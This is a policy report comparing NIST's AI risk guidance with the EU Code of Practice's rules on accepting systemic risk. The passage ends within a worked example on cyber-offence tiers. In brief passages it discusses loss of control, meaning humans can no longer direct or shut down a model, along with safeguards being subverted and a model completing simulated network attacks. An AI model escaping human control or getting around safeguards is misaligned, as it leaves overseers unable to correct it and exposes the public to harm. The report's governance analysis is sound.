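# NIST AI Risk Governance and the Safety Chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Compared

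## The NIST framework and the EU Code in outline

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, standards and technical guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and supplementary documents give organisations a voluntary method for finding and controlling the risks of artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on companies that put AI on the EU market, including a special set for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models in general, while its Safety and Security Chapter, called "the Code" in this report, covers only the most capable ones.

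A developer that sells the same model in the United States and the EU has an interest in doing its risk management work only once. Under both approaches, a developer looks for dangers before release, tests for them, puts people in charge of them and keeps records. It is less clear whether faithfully following the NIST guidance would also satisfy the EU duties, because similar headings can cover quite different requirements.

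### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. The resulting document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is for organisations of every size and sector, whatever they use AI for. Its voluntary character also reflects NIST's role, since the agency writes guidance and standards but does not license or fine AI developers.

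The AI RMF has four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, lines of responsibility, training and culture. Under Map, the organisation works out what a particular AI system is for, who will use it and where it could do harm, which should tell it enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks identified under Map. Under Manage, it acts on those risks, which includes deciding which to treat first, how to respond when something goes wrong and whether to deploy the system at all. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move on to Map and then the other functions, and go through them repeatedly, though it allows any order.

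Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, of which there are 72 in all. Each subcategory is a numbered outcome that the organisation chooses how to achieve. The full text of MAP 1.5, for example, is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organisation achieves this by deciding how much risk it will bear and recording the decision. NIST doesn't set a numerical limit, prescribe a method or require anyone outside the organisation to read the record. GOVERN 2.3 similarly calls for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems, but doesn't specify which executives or what taking responsibility involves. A companion Playbook suggests concrete steps for each outcome, which are also optional.

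An organisation may apply every subcategory of the AI RMF or select among them according to its resources and capabilities; NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they use the framework while doing quite different things. Readers learn little from a claim of "NIST alignment" unless the company shows which outcomes it pursued and how.

The AI RMF likewise does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, though it does help organisations rank their risks. NIST reasons that the acceptable level of risk depends on the application and use, shifts as policies and social norms change, and varies with an organisation's priorities and resources. For example, an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be too high in a system that doses medicine.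 NIST directs organisations to follow any criteria already set by law or sector rules, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own.

NIST also concedes in that passage that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to specify a tolerance. It was writing about AI in general, but the description seems to fit the most advanced general-purpose models, since developers still argue over how to measure their dangers, let alone how much danger to accept.

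### Guidance for generative and dual-use models

Two later documents narrow the distance between this general framework and the models that concern the EU. In NIST's usage a "profile" applies the functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology, and on 26 July 2024 the agency released one for generative AI, under the number NIST AI 600-1. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

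- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, meaning false output that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- breaches of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- poor arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- damage to the integrity of information
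- weakened information security, including easier hacking
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- opaque supply chains and components

The profile suggests just over 200 actions for these risks, each tied to a subcategory of the AI RMF. For example, one action under GOVERN 1.1, the outcome on understanding legal requirements, is to align the development and use of generative AI with applicable laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The actions are more specific than the outcomes they support, but no more binding. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page presents them as proposals for an organisation to adapt to its own goals and priorities.

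The other NIST document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), is closer still to the EU Code's subject. It covers foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications) whose abilities could also help an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for advanced models, wrote it around seven objectives. The developer anticipates how people might misuse the model, plans how to manage that risk, guards the model against theft and measures the risk. It then makes sure that safeguards are adequate before deployment, watches for misuse afterwards, and is open about what it has done. Most of these steps have counterparts in the Code.

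NIST published a first draft in the summer of 2024 and a second in January 2025. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed the second draft's fuller advice for companies elsewhere in the supply chain and its greater detail on what to do at which stage of a model's life. The group still wanted five changes, the first concerning risk thresholds. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties organisation, noted that the document does not help developers prevent improper bias in their models or the facilitation of unlawful discrimination. It did not consider these limits a fault and was glad that the second draft made them explicit. The restriction to misuse matters more for a comparison with the EU duties, because some of the dangers in the Code can arise without a malicious user.

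### Versions and status in October 2026

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current, but NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST's *Executive Summary* page for the framework repeats this instruction. In August 2026 that page still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017 and was last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. NIST does not appear to have published any revised text by early October.

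GOVERN 3 and MAP 1.2 would be obvious targets for a revision along those lines. GOVERN 3 is entirely about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2 refers to demographic diversity. The outcomes on risk tolerance and executive responsibility have nothing to do with the three subjects, so if NIST only makes the deletions, the comparison with EU law should come out much as it does today. NIST may go further. Under its numbering scheme, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would get a new first number. It has separately promised a formal review with outside input no later than 2028.

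The Generative AI Profile also remains unchanged since NIST released it in July 2024. The Action Plan's instruction concerned the AI RMF, but the profile's categories on information integrity and environmental impacts overlap with two of the subjects the White House wants removed, so if NIST revises the framework, it will probably revise the profile afterward. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its overview page.

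NIST AI 800-1 has the weakest standing of the three. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, invited comments until 15 March 2025. In December 2025, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed NIST as processing the responses, in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. No final version seems to have followed, so developers who use the document are probably still relying on a draft. The institute that produced it has since changed its name and its brief.

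Other names are changing too, though the contents of the AI RMF are not affected. The AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order leaves existing documents as they are. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* already calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

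### The EU duties and the Code

The part of the AI Act relevant here covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The strictest requirements for these models apply to those "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class.

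Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. It is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies and users that depend on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

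Article 55(1) gives the provider of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level arising from the model's development, release or use. It must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

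These requirements are demanding but very general. The article does not specify which tests reflect the state of the art, how soon "without undue delay" is, or when a risk is low enough to accept. The Code supplies that detail. Independent experts wrote it at the AI Office's invitation, in a process that began in September 2024 and drew on comments from about a thousand participants, including model developers, academics and civil society groups. Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the work on the Safety and Security Chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The article binds the provider whether or not it signs, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026.

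A provider that signs the Code (a "signatory") takes on ten commitments. The Code does not sort them under the four duties, so the right-hand column below arranges them by subject matter.

| Commitment | What the signatory undertakes | Duty it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Describe how it manages systemic risk, follow the description and keep it up to date | Risk assessment and mitigation |
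| 2. Systemic risk identification | Find the systemic risks that the model could pose and work out scenarios for them | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| 3. Systemic risk analysis | Gather evidence, evaluate the model, estimate each risk and monitor the model after release | Evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation |
| 4. Systemic risk acceptance determination | Judge the risks against criteria it has set and decide whether to proceed | Risk assessment and mitigation |
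| 5. Safety mitigations | Build safeguards into and around the model | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access | Cybersecurity |
| 7. Safety and Security Model Reports | Give the AI Office a document on the model's risks, evaluations, safeguards and the reasons for release | Evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation |
| 8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk across the company | Risk assessment and mitigation |
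| 9. Serious incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities by set deadlines | Incident reporting |
| 10. Additional documentation and transparency | Keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary | All four |

Each commitment contains more detailed "measures", and appendices add requirements for evaluations and security. While a subcategory in the AI RMF describes a condition of the organisation, a measure in the Code usually describes an action the signatory will take, often with a deadline or an authority that will receive the result.

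Under Commitment 2, signatories must use a structured process to look for systemic risks of every sort, and they must always examine four that the Code names. The first is the risk that a model helps bring about CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by lowering the expertise an attacker needs. The second, cyber offence, covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. The third, harmful manipulation, is the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The fourth, loss of control, means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

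### Organisations and systems, or one class of models

The AI RMF is for organisations that build AI systems or use ones built by others. NIST defines an AI system broadly enough to include a bank's credit scoring and a hospital's triage software. The Code covers how providers handle one class of models, of which few exist. A hospital that adopts the AI RMF has no use for the Code, but most companies that could sign the Code also build systems that raise the AI RMF's wider concerns, such as privacy and fairness.

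Much of the AI RMF's Map function depends on knowing the context of use, including the types of user and the settings of deployment. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know these for most of what its customers will build, and NIST acknowledges that developers often lack information about how people may use a system. The EU duties, by contrast, apply to the model before any particular use exists. A company that mapped its own chatbot under the AI RMF, however carefully, would have assessed only one product, while Article 55(1) concerns the risks of the underlying model wherever it is used.

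NIST's later documents reduce this mismatch but do not remove it. The Generative AI Profile still works through the outcomes of the AI RMF, and its twelve risks only partly match the Code's four. Both lists include CBRN weapons, and NIST's covers offensive hacking under information security. Its categories on information integrity and on the relation between people and AI partly cover harmful manipulation, but it has no category for loss of control. NIST said at the time that it had limited the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and set aside more speculative ones that future systems might bring. That choice was defensible in July 2024, but it leaves a gap relative to the Code, which has signatories examine loss of control for every model they assess. NIST AI 800-1 does focus on individual models, but it addresses what people might do with them, so it does not fill the gap either.

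### When NIST guidance acquires legal force

Voluntary guidance can have legal consequences when a statute or contract refers to it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers companies a defence against state enforcement if they discover a violation through internal review and otherwise substantially comply with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy that considers the AI RMF or a comparable standard. Colorado is no longer a safe example of a similar defence, though older summaries often cite it. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* describes a renamed statute on automated decisions, for which the state was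 still drafting rules on 6 October 2026.

In each case, the NIST framework has legal force only to the extent that the state's law provides. The AI Act contains no such reference to NIST, so a developer that wants EU regulators to credit its work under the AI RMF has to show that the work itself meets Article 55(1).

### The NIST-aligned developer

In this comparison, a "NIST-aligned developer" is one that carries out the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and NIST AI 800-1 in full, keeps records of what it does, and has not signed the Code. The definition specifies full implementation because users may choose their subcategories, so "follows NIST" can describe very different practices. The developer offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, so Article 55(1) applies to it.

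This developer is idealised in ways that favour it. It pursues all 72 subcategories, although NIST would let it choose among them. It treats the draft of NIST AI 800-1 as final, and it keeps records good enough to prove what it did. If even this developer would fall short of an EU duty, so would a company that follows NIST less closely, unless that company had made up the difference by other means.

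The NIST subcategory GOVERN 1.1 calls for an organisation to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI. If this included complying with Article 55, NIST alignment would satisfy EU law by definition and the comparison would be circular. Every deadline, test and threshold would come from the EU texts, and NIST would contribute only the advice to obey the law. This report therefore assumes that a NIST-aligned developer knows the EU duties exist, and examines how far the practices NIST itself describes would help the developer meet them.

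## What counts as satisfying the EU obligations

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has three ways to show that it meets the four duties in Article 55(1) of the AI Act. Article 55(2), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, lets the provider rely on a code of practice or comply with a harmonised European standard. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The duties are the same in every case, but the choice affects how much the provider must explain and what the Commission will check first.

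### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request to help companies apply an EU law. A provider that complies with one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities assume it meets the law unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard covers. For example, a standard on protecting models from theft would help a provider show that it meets its cybersecurity duty, but the provider would have to prove compliance with the other three duties some other way.

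No harmonised standard for these models appears to exist yet. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code only until such a standard is published. In September 2026 the European Commission was still inviting providers to sign the Code on its official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which did not mention a standard. The European standards bodies have so far worked mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which fall under a different part of the Act.

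In its guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the duties of model providers, the European Commission (2025) called codes of practice a temporary tool until standards are ready. If the standards bodies are late or do the work badly, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself and adopt them through a legally binding implementing act. Either the standards or the common specifications would probably replace the Code as the main point of reference, which would require a new comparison with NIST's guidance.

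### Why signing the Code does not give a presumption

Article 55(2) of the Act allows providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it attaches the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards. Its wording doesn't support commentators who credit the Code's signatories with that presumption. Public accounts of the Code make this mistake easy. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that decline to sign will miss out on legal certainty, and the Commission likewise promises signatories more of it on its page.

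The Commission reads the article the same way. Its guidelines state that compliance with harmonised standards brings the presumption of conformity, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reached the same conclusion when the Code came out. Objective A of the Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Another law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, concludes from this that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Reuters and the Commission seem to use the phrase in a different sense, so the briefing may not contradict them. A signatory can be fairly sure what the AI Office will look for, but has no guarantee that the office will find its conduct lawful.

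On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, found the Code to be an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, as Digital Policy Alert records. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports the Commission's opinion that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and that adherence may serve as evidence of compliance. The Commission also provided for a review at least every two years. It assessed only the contents of the Code. A provider that does everything in the Code should meet its duties, but the Commission still has to find out whether a particular signatory does.

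Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, also a law firm's briefing, says that the endorsement gave the Code "general validity". That appears to be a mistake. According to the guidelines, a code acquires general validity in the EU if the Commission approves it through an implementing act, which is separate from finding it adequate. The Commission does not seem to have adopted such an act. Its page for the Code cites only the adequacy finding and still describes the Code as voluntary.

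Signing still has considerable practical value. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Companies that haven't signed have no seat on the taskforce, although its discussions may well influence what the office comes to regard as normal practice.

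### What the Commission expects from a company that has not signed

The NIST-aligned developer has not signed the Code and has no harmonised standard to follow, so it must show alternative adequate means of compliance. The AI Act does not list these means. In its guidelines, the European Commission partly fills this gap by asking such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission's web page on applying the guidelines, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists this report among the documents for providers to submit through the Commission's secure online platform.

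For the explanation, the guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in a code the Commission has found adequate. Only one such code exists for these models. The NIST-aligned developer would list, for each measure in the Code, what it already does under NIST's guidance, with records to prove it. Where the two differ, it would either change its practice or argue that the practice satisfies Article 55(1) anyway.

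The guidelines offer the gap analysis as an example, so a provider could organise its report differently, perhaps under the four duties of Article 55(1). It would then have to persuade the AI Office from first principles that its tests reflect the state of the art and that its reporting is quick enough. The Code already answers those questions in detail, and the Commission has endorsed its answers. The Commission would also find it awkward to accept much less from a company that refused to sign than it demands from signatories, because that would reward refusal. The Code is therefore the practical yardstick even for developers that haven't signed it.

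The Code is not law. DLA Piper notes that it is not meant to impose new obligations, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) treats it as non-binding guidance. A provider therefore doesn't break the AI Act merely by departing from a measure in the Code. For example, Commitment 1 requires a Safety and Security Framework, but Article 55(1) does not mention one. A provider that kept the same information in several internal policies could reasonably argue that it met the underlying duty, provided that it could show the AI Office how the policies fit together. It would have a much harder time defending the absence of any adversarial testing, which Article 55(1) explicitly requires.

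If following NIST's guidance would lead a developer to do what a measure in the Code requires, the developer has a strong case that it complies on that point. If not, whether the difference matters depends on Article 55(1). The answer will sometimes be uncertain, partly because the Code is imprecise in places. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed that the drafters had reduced the detail on what signatories should include in their risk assessment frameworks and relied more on general principles.

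According to the guidelines, companies that don't sign the Code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Their submissions are confidential, so a developer that wants to rely on NIST's guidance can't look up how others have argued their case or how the Commission responded.

The guidelines behind all of this are not legally binding either. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it, but the Court of Justice of the EU could interpret the Act differently. A provider that ignored the suggested gap analysis would be taking a risk with its regulator, but would not be breaking the law for that reason alone.

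Two rules offer limited relief from the obligations. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but providers of later models must comply from the day of release. The Act also exempts some open-source models from certain documentation requirements, but according to the guidelines, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Whether NIST guidance could count as an international standard

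The introductory text of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter recognises, in recital (d), that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. If NIST's guidance counted as an international standard, a signatory could perhaps use its existing NIST work to satisfy parts of the Code.

This reading has some merit. The recital does not define "international standards", and the Code is a voluntary document whose terms need not carry the technical meanings they have in legislation. Companies in many countries use the AI RMF, and NIST developed it through open consultation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office may also take account of "relevant technical standards" when it assesses compliance, including on cybersecurity, accountability and governance. The guidelines single out harmonised standards but do not exclude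 others.

The case against it is stronger. NIST is an agency of one national government. EU Regulation 1025/2012, from which the AI Act takes its definition of a harmonised standard, also defines an international standard. That definition covers standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. The AI Office would probably start from it, and nothing in recital (d) points to a wider one.

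The AI RMF also may not count as a standard, because it leaves so much to each organisation. An auditor can certify that a company conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but not to an AI RMF subcategory such as MAP 1.5, which any recorded risk tolerance would satisfy. NIST AI 800-1 is more specific but is still a draft. NIST has published crosswalks that match the AI RMF to ISO standards, but these do not make its guidance an ISO standard.

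Even a generous reading of recital (d) would do little for the NIST-aligned developer, because the recital addresses signatories and the developer is not one. A signatory could rely on a standard only "to the extent" that it covers the Code's provisions, so the signatory would have to compare the two texts provision by provision, much as in the gap analysis. A company outside the Code has a better argument in the guidelines' sentence about technical standards, which allows the AI Office to give credit for NIST-based work without specifying how much.

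### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha. By September 2026 the European Commission's page listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Companies have been both added to the list and removed from it. Black Forest Labs, for example, was added later, while Accexible was on the list in April 2026 but not in the version of 1 August.

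A provider can sign the Code without having a model with systemic risk, and many of the 21 signatories probably have none. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to the reach of the Safety and Security Chapter. However, the signatories include most of the best-known Western developers of advanced models, so the Code already describes what much of the industry has promised to do.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 and was still absent from the list of signatories in September 2026. It said Europe was "heading down the wrong path" and argued that the Code restricts innovation, creates legal uncertainty, and contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the AI Act. If Meta is right about the last point, a company could fall short of some measures in the Code and still comply with Article 55(1). The Commission disagrees at least in part, since it found that the Code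 adequately expresses the Act's requirements.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. In the statement that Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* carried, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. The Commission accepts partial signature, though a provider loses the benefits of the Code for any chapter it leaves out. xAI must therefore show by alternative adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations, and this was still its position in September 2026. On systemic risk it stands with the full signatories.

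According to TechInformed, no Chinese company was on the first list, and major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026. If they offer models with systemic risk on the EU market, they face the same task as Meta and the NIST-aligned developer. None of these companies is known to have presented NIST's guidance to the AI Office as its means of compliance, so the NIST-aligned developer remains hypothetical.

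### What a comparison of the texts can establish

Comparing NIST's documents with the Code and the AI Act can identify EU duties that a developer might fail to meet despite doing everything NIST recommends. For example, if the Code requires a signatory to send a document to the AI Office and NIST's guidance never calls for one, a developer could follow all of that guidance without sending the document.

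Comparing the two documents cannot show what any company does. NIST's guidance allows developers to do more than it recommends, so a developer might respond to a brief subcategory with stricter tests than the Code requires. A signatory to the Code might neglect commitments that appear demanding. Article 55(1) applies to conduct, so the AI Office would have to judge a developer on its test results, safeguards and records, whatever guidance the developer had followed.

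## The texts compared: deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Testing and safeguards never remove all the risk from an advanced model, so the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under both NIST's guidance and the Code, developers should make this decision deliberately and record it. The Code is stricter about the form of the acceptance criteria and the allowance for error, and it commits a signatory to hold a model back if the risk is too high.

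### Risk tolerance in NIST's guidance

Four subcategories in NIST's framework apply to this decision. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation sets and documents its risk tolerance. GOVERN 1.3 calls for procedures that use this tolerance to determine how much risk management is needed, so a company with a lower tolerance would test the same system more heavily. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and demonstrates before deployment that the risk left after safeguards, called residual risk, does not exceed the tolerance. Under MANAGE 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed.

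A developer that achieved all four outcomes would have a real procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If it released a model whose measured risk exceeded its tolerance, it couldn't claim to have achieved MEASURE 2.6. But it could raise the tolerance before the release. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and the developer would achieve MAP 1.5 again once it documented the new one.

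The AI RMF comes closest to a prohibition in its introductory discussion of how to rank risks. There, NIST advises that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. It gives three examples: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

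The passage is hard to apply to the most advanced models because NIST doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present". Nearly every developer of such models concedes some chance that its product could contribute to a large-scale attack. If any chance is enough, they should all stop. Otherwise, each developer has to choose the probability at which it would stop. The passage is also not one of the 72 subcategories, so a company could work through all of them without deciding what would make it stop.

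The Generative AI Profile provides some of the missing detail. Its suggested actions under GOVERN 1.3 include setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, reviewing them as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, and preparing a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Another is to plan, before developing a highly capable model, how to test it periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. The NIST-aligned developer would therefore have thresholds in writing for at least some risks.

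NIST AI 800-1 is the most specific of the three documents about the period just before release. The developer uses its measurements of the model's capabilities to estimate how much misuse could result, adds matching safeguards, and deploys the model only if it has managed the risk adequately. NIST also suggests that developers consider a margin of safety between the estimated risk and their tolerance, with a wider margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. This is close to what the Code requires, but NIST AI 800-1 covers only misuse and only suggests that developers consider a margin.

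### Measure 4.1: tiers, justification and safety margin

Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has two measures. Measure 4.1 covers the criteria for acceptable risk and how the signatory applies them, and Measure 4.2 covers the decision that follows. The signatory must set out and justify its criteria in its Safety and Security Framework (the "Framework").

The signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it has identified. These are levels of risk, which it must define at least partly by what the model can do. For CBRN weapons, a tier might begin where the model gives an untrained person enough help to complete a key step in producing a known toxin. The signatory may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or an estimate of the resulting harm. The tiers must also be measurable. "We accept only low cyber risk"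 would be a documented tolerance under MAP 1.5 but not a tier, because no test result could show that the model had exceeded it.

Capabilities are a useful measure because a developer can test them before anyone gets hurt. The developer has no comparable way to observe the probability that a new model will contribute to an attack on a power grid. But capabilities are only one part of risk. A model that can break into networks is less dangerous when only 50 vetted companies have access to it than when anyone can download it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers' reliance on capability thresholds with established risk management standards, which typically base acceptance criteria on explicit methods for determining how much risk is tolerable.

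Measure 3.4 of the Code partly makes up for this by also requiring signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But these estimates can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a signatory can start with a precise test score and still reach its conclusion about harm largely by judgement.

At least one tier for each risk must lie beyond what the model has reached. Without this rule, a signatory could release a model that had passed every tier it had defined, and have no further tier at which it would have to reconsider. The Framework must also outline the safeguards each tier needs and estimate when the signatory expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory therefore has to plan for the next level of danger before a model reaches it. NIST AI 800-1 also has developers anticipate misuse, but it doesn't require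 a threshold that the current model hasn't reached.

A signatory may use other acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, but not for the four risks that the Code names. It therefore has to find some measurable capability even for harmful manipulation and loss of control. This is difficult because researchers have much less experience measuring whether a model could escape human control than whether it can exploit a software flaw. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions and found that they set detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but gave too little guidance on carrying them out, a criticism that applies well to this part of the Code.

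After defining the tiers, the signatory must explain how it will use them and justify why this ensures that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. Overall risk matters because a model could fall just short of a worrying tier for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and manipulation, and a developer that looked at each risk separately would find all three acceptable. The AI RMF has a partial counterpart in MANAGE 1.4, which defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks and calls for the organisation to document it, but not to judge whether it is acceptable.

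The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk may change.** For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment because users connect it to better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** The Code's main example is "under-elicitation", where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, perhaps because they gave it too little time. Signatories also have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
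- **The safeguards may fail.** Attackers may get around them or switch them off, and the Code also allows for safeguards being subverted.

The signatory chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The AI RMF also advises organisations to report measures of uncertainty with their test results, but a developer can do so and still ignore the uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the uncertainty to affect that decision.

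### Measure 4.2: what follows from the decision

Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary, and add safeguards or strengthen security. It must also, before proceeding, identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable, since the new safeguards may not work or may create problems of their own.

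The same steps apply if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, also interprets the measure as covering present and foreseeable risks. A signatory therefore can't wait for a model to cross a tier if its tests show the model quickly approaching that tier.

NIST's guidance includes similar actions. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, which would cover withdrawing a dangerous model. However, MANAGE 1.1 only calls for the organisation to decide whether to proceed. It doesn't specify which findings should lead to which decision, and because it also covers whether the system achieves its purposes, the organisation can weigh usefulness against danger. Measure 4.2 makes the decision depend on risk alone. A signatory might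 still try to include the model's benefits in its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to defend that definition in its Framework and explain in its Model Report why it went ahead.

Neither text gives much guidance on models whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. Withdrawing or recalling a downloadable model would achieve little, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on the decision it makes before release. A wider safety margin seems the natural response, and both the Code's standard of appropriateness and NIST's advice on severe or uncertain risks would support one.

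### A worked example

Suppose a developer defines a tier for cyber offence that a model reaches when it completes a simulated attack on a computer network in half of its runs. The developer will offer any model that reaches this tier only to vetted organisations. Both the 50% threshold and the access rule are invented for this example.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

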